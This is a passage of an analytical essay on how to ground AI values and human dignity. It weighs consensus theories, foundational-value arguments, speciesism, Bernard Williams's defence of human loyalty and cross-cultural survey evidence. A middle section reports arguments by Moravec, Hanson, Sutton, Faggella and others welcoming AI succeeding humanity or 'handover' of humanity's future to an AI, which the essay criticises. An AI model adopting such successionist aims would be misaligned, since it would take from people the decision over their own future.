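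This is a good answer to the problem of one assistant with one set of defaults for a hundred countries, but it does not help someone whose own community treats her badly. Leibo and colleagues list several conceptions of fairness that societies hold, including upholding hierarchies such as caste. A village where the lowest caste has stopped complaining may be very stable. Leibo and colleagues deny that their view is relativist, arguing that people can study methods of coexistence rigorously whatever the local norms are. Their argument shows that some methods keep the peace better than others, but not that the resulting peace is fair.

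They do say that communities must respect "broader societal constraints", and that liberal democracies rightly defend some widely held principles, such as the condemnation of war crimes. A protection for dignity would have to be among those constraints. Somebody must then decide what the constraints are and justify them to the village, which is the problem Gabriel was trying to solve. The two approaches therefore work better together, with a short list of common limits and much local variation within them.

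Leibo and colleagues also go further than they need to when they blur the distinction between fact and opinion by arguing that standards of evidence are as culturally contingent as other norms. A health ministry can accept that families will always disagree about how to tell a dying man his prognosis, and still insist that the AI assistant get the prognosis right.

### What any society needs in order to exist

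A rival strategy starts from what humanity needs in order to exist, which avoids the question of who agrees. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (Hou and Green, 2023) uses this approach to derive five values: survival, sustainable existence across generations, society, education and truth. Human beings cannot survive alone, so they need society. Skilled people die, so others must learn what they knew. A group that believes too many falsehoods will make dangerous mistakes, such as eating poisonous plants. These requirements apply to groups, so no particular person has to have children or go to school.

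Hou and Green defend each value by supposing that people sought its opposite. Humanity would then die out, leaving nobody to value anything. Seeking extinction therefore means "valuing non-valuing", which they call a contradiction. It is self-defeating but not contradictory. A chess club can vote to dissolve itself, even though it can then hold no more votes, and someone who thinks human life contains too much suffering can consistently hope that it ends. The argument works better as the conditional claim that anyone who wants any human project to continue, whether a religion or a football league, has reason to protect these five values.

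The idea of foundational values supports some of the protections people want from AI. Truth and education count as foundational because it is easy to say what would fail without them. If companies gave all their beginners' work to AI and no new experts emerged, they would damage something that every later generation needs.

The argument gives much less support to equality. Hou and Green derive society from the need to avoid complete isolation, but slaves are not completely isolated. Sparta lasted for centuries, raised its children with great care and kept a large population of helots in bondage. Aristotle, whom Hou and Green cite in support of society, education and truth, also thought that some people were slaves by nature. Hou and Green place the UN's goals of gender equality and reduced inequality under society, but their derivation doesn't justify including them. The legal philosopher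 H. L. A. Hart made a similar attempt in 1961, deriving limits on violence and theft from the aim of survival. He admitted that a society could survive while giving those protections only to some of its members.

A defender could reply that unequal societies make more mistakes because nobody listens to the people at the bottom. That is often true, and it gives rulers a reason to listen. But Hou and Green require only that people's beliefs be true enough for the group to survive, so the rulers could stop listening once they knew enough for that. The need to avoid mistakes also gives rulers no reason to regard the people they listen to as equals.

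AI makes this weakness more serious. Rulers have usually needed farmers, soldiers and clerks, and that need gave ordinary people some bargaining power. If machines did most of the work, a small group could keep a society going without much help. An argument based on what society needs would then protect fewer people. This is why defenders of intrinsic dignity refused to base a person's worth on usefulness.

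Leibo and colleagues raise a different doubt, observing that many cultures rank sacred values above survival and that even the goal of preventing extinction forces choices about which parts of human life must survive. Hou and Green accept that societies will interpret the five values differently, sometimes in conflicting ways, and leave open whether AI could satisfy all of them, so they still need agreement. An overlapping consensus can at least include equality, because Christians, Kantians and others already believe in it.

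### Whether a consensus can secure dignity

Octavian-Mihai Machidon of the University of Ljubljana argues in *Upholding human dignity in AI* (2024) that dignity must not depend on agreement, because opinion shifts with fashion and powerful companies can influence it. He follows Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, who argued in 2004 that popular consensus cannot define moral truth. Machidon's main example is social media, where a platform's algorithms can work out that a user is a child and still show her videos about extreme dieting, while the company lobbies against stricter laws. He also cites a review of 200 documents on AI ethics and governance, only 6% of which mentioned children's rights.

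Part of this objection depends on treating Gabriel's view as deference to majority opinion. Voting is only one of the methods he considers. Another is the veil of ignorance, which is based on what people would choose under fair conditions, and an opinion poll cannot show that. An overlapping consensus also has to be stable, which means that people keep endorsing the principles after seeing them in practice.

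Accepting the theory also doesn't require believing that agreement makes dignity real. A Catholic who joins the consensus can still believe that God gave people their worth and that a majority who denied it would be wrong. A Kantian can also believe that such a majority would be wrong, for his own reasons. If the consensus began to fail, both would still have grounds for defending human dignity. A single official foundation would be more fragile in one respect, because a government that based its laws on one faith would have trouble defending them once most citizens had left that faith.

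Machidon's remedy looks much like what he criticises. He relies on the UN's human rights documents and on the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which representatives of eleven world religions signed at Hiroshima in 2024. Buddhists and Zoroastrians signed for their own reasons, not because they had accepted Ratzinger's theology. The varied supporters of the Pro-Human AI Declaration also agreed for their own reasons.

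Machidon is right that something must stay fixed while opinion changes. Law can provide some of that stability. West Germany's constitution forbids parliament to amend away its commitment to human dignity, however large the majority. But people wrote that rule, and judges and citizens have to keep enforcing it. Even a true moral principle would not have protected the girl from the dieting videos if no one had been willing to act on it. Machidon makes a strong moral point when he says that protecting children should not wait for a political consensus, but a legislature still has to pass the bill.

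### The same words for different things

People may also agree on a word and mean different things by it, as Herbert Read warned UNESCO. Gabriel discusses a 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed on what these principles meant and whom they applied to. "Fairness" might require only that a program treat applicants without bias, or it might also cover who profits from it. More of the documents came from companies than from any other source, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America. Gabriel concedes that these shared terms may be "placeholders" and that talk of a consensus on AI may be premature.

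People who support a rule for different reasons can also come to disagree about it later. Suppose a German judge and a Thai monk both support a ban on companion apps that feign hurt feelings. The judge objects because the company deceives its customers, and the monk because it feeds their craving. Then the company starts telling its customers exactly what the app does, and many of them sign up anyway. The judge may drop her objection, but the monk has no reason to drop his. They had agreed only about the case where customers were deceived, and the wording of the ban didn't show that limit.

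People can agree about cases even when they cannot agree on principles. In the 1970s, a US national commission drew up rules for medical research on human subjects. Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who worked for it, reported that its members, who came from different professions and faiths, usually agreed on what to recommend about particular kinds of research but disagreed about why. They agreed on substance as well as wording, since their recommendations specified which experiments a hospital could run.

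This suggests a better way to write principles for AI. Before the parties sign a commitment to dignity, they could go through thirty cases together, from voice fraud to the bus driver's robot, and record their verdicts. They would probably all condemn the fraud but disagree about the robot. The cases they agree on would give "dignity" some shared meaning, and the others would show where each country or community should decide for itself. The parties will still disagree about new cases, as judges who share a constitution do. They would then need one of the institutions that Leibo and colleagues emphasise, such as a court or committee, whose rulings they accept even when they lose.

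### Turning values into targets

Writing values down may damage the practices that sustain them. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, argues that AI developers make three doubtful assumptions: that they can infer values from behaviour and quantify them, that the resulting numbers capture what matters, and that a well-defined value is suitable to optimise. She thinks values arise and change through what people do together. She draws on Marcel Mauss's study of gifts, in which a proper return comes only after a delay. Someone who pays for a birthday present on the spot turns it into a purchase, a difference that a program recording only what was exchanged would miss.

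Schmer-Galunder compares this to German scientific forestry, which replaced mixed woodland with evenly spaced timber trees. Timber yields rose, and the method spread around the world. But the foresters had cleared the undergrowth that kept the soil healthy, and generations later the forests began to die. Something similar could happen to condolence letters. If a company measured friendship by the number of kind messages its users exchanged, its assistant could easily triple that number by drafting them. The widow would get ninety letters, and the company would report the increase as evidence that people were closer than ever.

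This is a serious objection to using AI to maximise human values. It applies when developers use any test of flourishing as a training target, or score a product's respect for dignity by how respected its users feel. It is a much weaker objection to prohibitions. A rule that companies may not deceive their customers, for example, lets people work out for themselves how to be friends, because it doesn't define friendship or require anyone to produce more of it.

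Rights can also protect practices directly. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) traces cultural rights to Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone a right to take part in cultural life. The paper adds that this right is limited because it must coexist with equality and respect for dignity.

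Those limits matter because practices can be unjust. One of Schmer-Galunder's examples is the Balinese cockfight, as the anthropologist Clifford Geertz described it. Men bet large sums on birds that are likely to lose because the bets show loyalty to their kin and defend their standing, though this can look irrational to outsiders. She notes that women may not take part. Geertz's account explains what the fight means to the men, but it can't determine what the women are owed. Schmer-Galunder wants communities to have more authority over how outsiders interpret their values, and admits that anthropology long served colonial governments by imposing categories on other people. But a company that consults only the men would repeat that mistake on a smaller scale by imposing the men's categories on the women.

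A government that accepts her warning can still protect the conditions for a practice without regulating its content. For example, it could require employers to give people time off when a friend dies. Some people would use the time to write to the friend's widow and others to sit with her, and the government would not need to keep track of either.

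## The case against giving humanity special protection

People might object to a law that protects "humanity" for different reasons, and each objection needs a separate answer. A surgeon who wants to implant memory chips might argue that technology can improve human beings. A historian of slavery might object that the word "human" has usually excluded some people. An animal-rights campaigner might say that species is the wrong thing to care about, and an engineer who hopes machines will take humanity's place might believe that something better is coming.

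### Improving on human nature

Transhumanists want technologies that would give people longer healthy lives, sharper minds and more control over their moods, and they want individuals to decide whether to use them. In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) answers two fears about the "posthuman" beings that might result. One is that becoming posthuman would degrade a person. The bioethicist Leon Kass predicted that people who mastered their own nature would end up like contented cows, and pointed to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bostrom replies that Huxley's citizens are not posthuman, because their rulers have deliberately stunted most of them, the reverse of what transhumanists propose. He adds that nature is a poor guide to what is good, since malaria and dementia are natural.

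The other fear is that enhancing some people would harm those who remain unenhanced. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama thought that equal dignity depends on something all human beings share, which he called "Factor X", and that giving up this idea was dangerous. Bostrom interprets this as a worry that infants, the mentally disabled or the unenhanced would lose some of their standing if other people were enhanced. Bostrom answers that societies can extend respect to more people without taking it from others. Western societies did this when they granted full moral status to women, to men without property and to people who were not white. He thinks they could extend it again to whoever needs it, whether "flesh or silicon".

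Much of this is right, and the idea of intrinsic dignity supports it. If a woman's worth does not depend on how much she can remember, a better memory cannot reduce it. But Bostrom says dignity consists in what people are and what they have the potential to become, and he suggests deciding separately about patients with late-stage Alzheimer's disease, who are very close to the people Fukuyama was worried about. Bostrom has not fully answered Fukuyama until he says what protects a man who has lost his memory.

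On the risk of violence, Bostrom observes that the tallest nine-tenths of the population could already band together and kill the shortest tenth, but don't. This is reassuring only about modest enhancements, because tall people have short children and short friends, and height gives them little power. Bostrom accepts that a being able to take over the planet would be different. He thinks anyone who wants to launch a superintelligent machine should first have to make a strong case that doing so is safer than the alternative. A person can agree with all of this and still want strong protections for humanity.

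### Who counted as human

Academic posthumanists, such as the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, argue that "the human" was never a neutral category. When European philosophers wrote about man, they tended to picture a healthy white man who owned property, and they ranked other people by how closely they resembled him. The Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter similarly argued that, under colonialism, Europeans treated their own idea of man as if it described the whole species.

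Critics have plenty of evidence that appeals to "humanity" can leave people out. French revolutionaries proclaimed the rights of man in 1789, but French women could not vote until 1944. A company that trains an assistant on "human values" can easily repeat the mistake, because it has to get those values from particular people. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", which described the standard training method, reports using about forty contractors. Disabled people also have reason to ask whose idea of a normal body lies behind a ban on "dehumanising" technology.

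People who fought these exclusions often appealed to the category that had excluded them. Josiah Wedgwood's 1787 medallion for British abolitionists shows a man in chains who asks, "Am I not a man and a brother?" Posthumanists can fairly criticize the medallion for showing him on his knees, asking for admission on terms that other people set. But the simplest account of what slave traders got wrong is that they refused to treat human beings as human. Posthumanists give a good reason to reject narrow definitions of humanity and to ask who helped write any law that relies on one, but much less reason to stop protecting everyone those definitions should have included.

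### Whether species matters

The philosopher Peter Singer regards favouring one's own species as a prejudice like racism, and critics who agree with him call it speciesism. Their best argument is that kicking a dog is wrong because it hurts the dog, and the dog's species is not part of the reason. If so, equal pain matters equally wherever it occurs, and a machine that could feel the same pain as a dog or a child would have the same claim to protection.

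Singer thinks killing most human beings is worse than killing most animals because most humans are aware of themselves as existing over time. But newborn babies lack this awareness and people with advanced dementia may have lost it, so he does not give them the same protection on this ground. He has defended the controversial conclusions of this view, including some about infanticide.

Other philosophers have applied a similar argument to dignity. Rueda and colleagues report that John-Stewart Gordon concluded that an AI could have dignity in the Kantian sense if it acquired the right properties. Kęstutis Mosakas built on this, arguing that a being's dignity does not depend on what it is made of or how it originated. This is a natural way to read Kant, who meant his moral law for rational beings in general, although his formula refers to humanity. The philosopher Krämer thinks the word "dignity"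 only confuses the debate about robots.

A Kantian and a follower of Singer might protect different machines. If a program could reason and set moral rules for itself but felt nothing, the Kantian could grant it dignity, while the follower of Singer would find no interests to protect. The follower of Singer would protect a machine that could suffer but not reason, and the Kantian would not. A person can accept either view and still doubt that any existing machine qualifies. It is also hard to check whether one does, because a company that can make a companion app sound hurt can just as easily make it claim to be in pain.

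### Welcoming a successor

Some writers go much further and welcome AI taking humanity's place. In a passage from *Mind Children* quoted in The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", though he did not regard this as oblivion. According to Platt's *Superhumanism*, Moravec expected robots to become as smart as people by 2040 and then displace them, but he was not worried, because he thought the robots would love us.

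The economist Robin Hanson gives a fuller argument in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). He thinks people fear AIs as they would invading aliens, even though AIs are "literally our descendants". He argues that humans have passed on more of their behaviour through culture than through DNA for at least ten thousand years. In his view, engineers are now giving AIs human tendencies such as laughter, friendship and a love of liberty, and those AIs will pass them on to the AIs they build. He compares opponents of AI to someone who would ban people from leaving Earth for fear that the settlers' descendants, who would be humanity's descendants too, might one day outnumber and attack those who stayed.

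Children who inherit a farm are not entitled to force their parents off it, even though parents accept that their children will outlive them and may live in ways they find strange. Hanson also argues that natural selection favours instincts that serve one's descendants, but that is no reason to follow those instincts. People who use contraception, for example, are not making a moral mistake. His argument also depends on the assumption that AIs would really continue human friendship, rather than only produce convincing sentences about it.

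Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that succession by AI, or by people augmented with it, is inevitable. He gave four reasons:

1. No government or organisation can decide for humanity as a whole, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
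3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton thinks people can choose to see AIs as "our offspring" and take pride in them, or to be horrified. In *The future of AI*, a lecture abstract, he recommends embracing the change with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He told Jacobin for *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that the light of humanity "can go on without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, replied in the same article that this was "playing dice with humanity's future" and that he thought it should be a crime.

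Even if all four of Sutton's reasons are sound, they show only that succession will happen. People can still care what form it takes, just as they care how they will live in old age, and Sutton accepts that some outcomes would be bad. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human, so counting AIs as part of humanity would not make it safe to hand them power. Later in the conversation, Sutton said that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people. This is a large concession, because a laboratory that built humanity's replacement would be imposing it on billions of people who had not agreed.

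More recent defenders include the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, who held a symposium on the subject in a San Francisco mansion. In a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he says the aim should be an intelligence so wise that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" determine the future of life. This standard requires a wise successor but doesn't specify whose preference counts, and Faggella might accept a successor that other people, such as a farmer in Kenya, would still reject.

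Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, warns that the label obscures a larger group, the many people in Silicon Valley who reject replacement by AI but still want posthumans to replace the biological species, provided that these are transformed human beings. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander doubts that a merger of humans and AI would last. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. If he is right, people could not keep up with AI by enhancing themselves. But most of life is not a competition with machines, so they might still enhance themselves to hear better or live longer.

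### Williams and the human prejudice

The English philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity without claiming that human beings are the best thing in the universe. In *The Human Prejudice* he agrees with the critics that people have no special importance to the universe. But he thinks nothing else is important to it either, so human life can't be judged by that standard. Importance then depends on the point of view of creatures who care about things. From the human point of view, he writes, it is hardly surprising that human beings are "more important to us".

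To rescuers, the fact that the people in a burning building are human is reason enough to save them, and they do not ask how rational those people are. Singer wants a better reason, such as self-awareness. Williams asks why self-awareness should count when being human does not. If it counts because people value it, then being human counts too, because people also value human beings. If it counts because a world with self-awareness is simply better, the critic is relying on the same cosmic ranking that Williams has just rejected.

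In *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), Christopher Grau defends Williams against Singer and the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu. Savulescu argues that pain's badness gives us a reason to relieve it, whether or not anyone disapproves of pain. That seems true, but Williams never denied that suffering matters, and he thought concern for animals was part of being humane. To refute Williams, Savulescu would have to show that nothing else matters in the same way.

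Savulescu also calls species arbitrary, since it depends on chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines people discovering that half the population is made of silicon. They would probably not be much bothered, and he concludes that species never mattered to them. Grau replies that in ordinary moral life "human being" refers to a kind of creature that people recognise and live among, not to a genetic category, so the silicon neighbours would still be human beings. This is a good reply, but it makes Williams's position less exclusive than it first appears. If silicon neighbours can count as human in the sense that matters, so might a machine that had grown up among people and shared their lives.

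The main thought experiment in Williams's essay concerns aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than people at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to instability, so they propose to painlessly rid human beings of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Some people would collaborate, while others would organise under the slogan "Defend humanity". Williams compares the resisters to members of an ethnic group who don't want a larger group to absorb them. He thinks their appeal to loyalty makes sense, though it is open to argument. He then supposes that the aliens conclude that this part of the universe would be better without human beings. People who recognise only impartial principles might have to agree, and he thinks the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

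Singer answers that even in that case he is on the side that does what is right, though he thinks it far-fetched that a fair judge would ever reach such a verdict. Savulescu says people could resist out of self-interest. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams asked whether they could resist on moral grounds. Savulescu also concedes that, on one version of his view, smarter people have more of a right to live. Anyone who wants equal protection for a retired bus driver and his surgeon should find that hard to accept.

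But a Kantian can refuse the aliens without appealing to loyalty, because they propose to remake people without their consent. That would be just as wrong if human beings did it to the aliens. Williams's example is therefore much stronger against people who judge actions only by their results. Loyalty could still make a difference if the aliens asked for consent and most people gave it. A Kantian might then have no objection, but someone loyal to humanity could still think that people were giving up something they should have kept.

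People who build AI are now discussing a version of this choice. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many of them in San Francisco regard "handover", in which humanity survives in comfort while an AI directs its future, as one of the better outcomes. She quotes Alexander, who would tell a godlike AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit" once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks what role the consent of most of humanity plays in this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls handover deeply unwanted, but says that not building superintelligent AI is the only alternative he knows of that is no worse. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has rejected handover. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing and his colleagues' statements suggest otherwise.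 Unlike the aliens in Bernard Williams's story, whom people could not stop from coming, an AI of this kind will arrive only if someone builds it.

### Whether the same defence would excuse a racist

Critics say that "she's human" has the same form as "she's white", so if the first is a good reason, a racist can use the second. Williams answers that racists have seldom relied on race alone. When asked for a justification, they made false and self-serving claims that black people were less intelligent or less moral. People who rescue human beings from fires don't justify it with claims of that kind. Savulescu objects that this is an accident of history, because a racist could appeal to race alone.

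A racist can use Williams's argument too, by saying calmly that white people matter more to him and that he makes no claim about the universe. Elsewhere in *The Human Prejudice*, Williams more helpfully writes that the only question about animals is how people should treat them, since animals can't ask for a justification or understand one. A white man who thinks the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because they can speak for themselves. On this view, a group that favors its own members must justify doing so to anyone who can challenge it, which racists have never honestly done.

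Loyalty also justifies much less than racists have wanted. A father may save his own daughter first from a sinking boat, but he may not push another child out to make room for her coat. Similarly, people could spend more on a children's ward than on an animal shelter and still accept limits on how they treat animals. Grau, who defends the moral importance of being human, finds the arguments against factory farming "utterly convincing".

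The psychological evidence is less favourable to Williams's side. Researchers writing for the Oxford Uehiro Centre developed a questionnaire to measure speciesism, and found that people who score higher on it also tend to be more racist, sexist and homophobic. They take this to support the philosophers' analogy. The finding is good evidence that the same attitudes often lie behind speciesism and these other prejudices, and a reason to be wary of politicians who say "humans first". But two beliefs that appeal to the same people need not be equally mistaken.

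Cantens notes in *Racism, Speciesism, and the Argument from Analogy* that members of oppressed groups have criticised the comparison with animals as dehumanising. Their objection shows how much two criticisms of "humanity" can differ. Posthumanists complain that Europeans treated other people as less than human, a complaint that has force partly because being human matters, while Singer's followers want being human to matter less.

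Williams's answer to the racist also has a consequence for AI. If people must justify loyalty to their own kind to anyone who can challenge it, they would owe that justification to a machine that understood the question and cared about the answer. Present chatbots can argue eloquently for their own rights, but this is little evidence that they understand or care, because they learned from human writing that includes many such arguments.

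### Where the views really conflict

The bus driver's daughter can keep her Sundays with her father and also believe that it would be wrong to torment his robot if the robot could suffer. Laws against cruelty to dogs have not weakened families. Conflicts would arise when resources were scarce, for example if a blackout left a hospital with enough power for either a ward or a sentient machine. Williams's argument from loyalty favours the ward, while Singer would want to compare what each stood to lose. People already set priorities between humans and animals without deciding that either counts for nothing.

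If every sentient program counted as much as a human patient, a company could make a million copies overnight, and their combined interests would outweigh those of the patients in any hospital. A society that gave machines equal weight would therefore need strict rules about who could create them. This is a reason to be cautious about making such machines, but whether the law should treat an AI as a person is a separate question.

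Enhancement divides people more deeply. Leo XIV wants nobody to surpass humanity and Bostrom hopes somebody will, so no law on altering human embryos can satisfy them both. But they could agree to forbid forced enhancement and to protect the equal standing of people who decline it.

Replacing humanity doesn't allow that kind of division. A government can fund both a hospital ward and an animal shelter, but it can't both ban a company from building humanity's successor and allow it. People who are unsure have good reason to support the ban, because a later legislature could repeal it, while extinction is permanent. Sutton thinks it sounds entitled to say that "we are here first" and should always have things our way. But people can object to replacement without claiming to own the future, on the grounds that a few laboratories have no right to decide that today's children will be among the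 last humans.

A ban of this kind would not cover every way human history might end. For example, people might freely choose to have fewer children over several centuries and leave more and more of the world to machines they had come to love. This would meet Sutton's condition that change be voluntary. Someone who shared Williams's loyalty could still mourn the outcome, but they would have no one to blame for it and there would be no obvious act to prohibit.

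## Whether the same values are found across cultures

People can agree on which values they recognise, how they rank them and how they apply them. Two families, one in Lagos and one in Leeds, might agree that children should look after their ageing parents and that this matters more than a promotion at work, but disagree about whether a robot that keeps a father company when nobody visits counts as looking after him. People who say that humanity shares its values often have evidence for only one of these three kinds of agreement.

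### What societies praise

The broadest evidence about which values societies recognise comes from ethnographies, which anthropologists write after living in a community. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) used ethnographies to test the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting property. The researchers took a random sample of 60 well-documented societies from six regions. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of material, including work by someone who had lived there for over a year and knew the language. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and recorded whether each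 one showed approval or disapproval of any of the seven behaviours.

Of 962 such judgments, 961 were approving. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft as a show of dominance. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk show approval of respecting property.

This is strong evidence against the claim that some societies consider ordinary moral values bad. It is weaker evidence that every society holds all seven values, because the average society's records showed only 4.4 of them, and fairness appeared in just nine societies. Curry and colleagues think sparse records explain many of the gaps, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive also showed more of the values. That is plausible, but missing records are not evidence that the values are universal.

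Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies by having a program count words. They built lists of words associated with each value, such as "gallant" for heroism and "second fiddle" for deference, and ran them over 1.6 million words of ethnography. The table compares the share of societies in which each method detected each value. (The program's figures for bravery also include generosity.)

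| Value | Human readers, 60 societies | Program, same 60 | Program, all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The program usually flags too many paragraphs. Human readers had marked 138 paragraphs as approving of family values. When the program was run on the same paragraphs they had read, it flagged 579, and only 110 of those were correct. It also can't distinguish a passage that praises helping relatives from one that condemns it. The two studies share an author and an archive, so the larger one adds less independent support than its size suggests.

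Both depend on what ethnographers noticed and whom they asked. One ethnographer wrote that the Navajo insist on repaying every debt. Another wrote that they regard help as free, and quoted a man who expressed thanks by saying "you can do it again some day". Because the archive sorts its material by society, it can't show whether women disagreed with men or the poor with the rich. An ethnographer who spoke mostly to elders could easily conclude that everyone respects elders. *Gods are watching and so what?* adds that studies of this kind suffer from missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated ways of classifying beliefs.

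The seven values also leave out much of what people hope to protect from AI. Curry and colleagues' instructions to their readers counted favouring one's own group and going to war for it as examples of helping the group. The instructions described respecting property as not stealing, "from your group at least". A society could therefore hold all seven values and think that no one has a duty to help a stranger who collapses in the street. The results show that approval of cooperation is very widespread, but the study didn't test whether people recognise a shared humanity beyond their group.

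### How people rank their values

Curry and colleagues could not measure which values a society put first, but their impression was that the order varied, with family coming before the group in some places and after it in others. Surveys are better suited to this question. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, analysed answers from 63 nations. Participants rated more than fifty values, such as honesty, social justice and wealth, as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 for a value they opposed to 7 for one of supreme importance. The researchers then grouped the values into ten types.

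Benevolence, which includes being honest, helpful and loyal to people one is close to, ranked first on average. Self-direction (independent thought and choice) and universalism (concern for everyone, including outsiders) came next, and power came last. Schwartz and Bardi used correlations to measure how well this order fitted each nation. A correlation is 1 when two sets of ratings follow exactly the same pattern. The average correlation between one nation's ratings and those of the others was 0.92 for adults in 13 nations, 0.90 for teachers in 56 and 0.91 for students in 54.

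Groups whose ratings correlate this highly can still differ in how much weight they give each value. The average ratings of teachers and students correlated at 0.93, yet the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten value types. Teachers cared more about security and tradition, and students more about achievement and pleasure. Similarly, two countries can both rank kindness above security and still disagree about how much privacy to give up for security.

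The largest exception was Africa. Black African teachers and students put conformity first on average and gave unusually little importance to self-direction. Schwartz and Bardi suspect that unreliable answers explain part of the difference, because rating abstract words on a numerical scale is a strange task for many people. But the same different order appeared across the African samples, and more than a billion people live in sub-Saharan Africa. The survey of ordinary adults could not test whether Black Africans more generally share this order, because its only African participants were employed white people in one South African town, whose ratings matched the international average more closely than any other nation's.

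The survey existed in 39 languages, and 45 of its values related to one another in much the same way everywhere, which suggests that translation changed their meaning little. *Measuring the refined theory of individual values* (2022) tested a newer questionnaire in 49 cultural groups and found that it measured 15 of 19 values reliably in the vast majority of those groups. Even so, people who agree on what helpfulness means and rate it highly may have different people in mind to help.

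Universalism ranked high in Schwartz and Bardi's survey, but below loyalty to people one knows. Krys et al. (2023) found a similar preference among 12,819 people in 49 countries, who valued their family's happiness slightly above their own. Attitudes to outsiders are less uniform. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, which analysed answers from 147,260 people in 88 countries, lists beliefs about out-groups, religious values and sexuality among the areas that vary significantly between cultures.

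### The same value in different cases

People who rank values alike can still disagree when two important values conflict, as the philosopher David Wong notes in a comment published with Curry and colleagues' study. Confucius and the later Confucian Xunzi both valued family and justice, but Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi said that a son should follow what is right when his father does not.

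The best-known experiment on applying values to machines is the Moral Machine, a website that Edmond Awad and colleagues described in 2018. It showed visitors a self-driving car that could not stop and asked whom it should kill. Visitors from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions. Overall, they preferred to save people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. But countries fell into three clusters, labeled Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included Japan and Indonesia, than in the Southern one, which included much of Latin America. The visitors were volunteers with internet access, many of them young men, so their answers do not reliably represent the views of whole countries.

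In the trolley problem, people must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, two other commentators on Curry and colleagues' study, say that people judge the sacrifice impermissible. But *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that people in a farming community in Nicaragua were very willing to accept it.

Some apparent differences between cultures shrink on closer study. Courts in Europe and the United States usually treat deliberate harm as worse than an accident, and *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* examines whether some societies judge only by what happened. In *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, Astuti and Bloch (2015) found that Malagasy people fully understand the difference between deliberate and accidental wrongdoing, even in cases of incest, but consider both who is to blame and what such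 an act would do to their society. Madagascar had seemed to be a place where only outcomes mattered because people there expect incest to bring catastrophe, even if the couple did not know they were related, and expect innocent people to suffer for it.

People in different places also share some less admirable habits of moral judgment. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, found that people judged a wrong less severely if it had happened far away or long ago, or if an authority had approved it. People within the same culture can also disagree about what is fair. Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one person did three times as much work as another for a shared payment. The person who did more work thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the other preferred an equal split as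 fairer.

### What people want from AI and fear losing

In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied which principles users want AI to follow. They asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between pairs of imaginary AI systems. Each participant made eleven choices about systems for medicine, bank loans or education. Each system came with four of eleven principles, taken from the review of 84 documents that Gabriel also discussed. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much each principle mattered to participants.

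Overall, people valued privacy, fairness and transparency most, and sustainability and solidarity least. Dignity ranked seventh. The preferences were mild. The estimates imply that if two systems differed only in that one offered privacy and the other solidarity, people would choose the one with privacy about 56% of the time. The figure would be 60% in Australia and 52% in China, where people valued fairness and transparency most. Priorities also varied by setting, with fairness ranking first for bank loans and avoiding harm becoming much more important in medicine.

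In the study by Carroll and colleagues, 47% of all participants showed almost no preferences, apart from a slight one for responsibility. The researchers call this group "ethically disengaged" and suggest that its members trust institutions to oversee AI, but people who clicked through the choices without reading them would produce similar results. Chinese participants, whom the researchers recruited through a different company, were more likely to fall into this group. Differences in attention may therefore explain part of the national difference, including Chinese participants' apparent lack of concern about privacy.

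Dignity's low score is also hard to interpret because the experiment measures what makes people choose one product over another, which can differ from what they would refuse to lose. For example, few people choose a restaurant because its food is safe, but most would refuse to eat at one where it wasn't.

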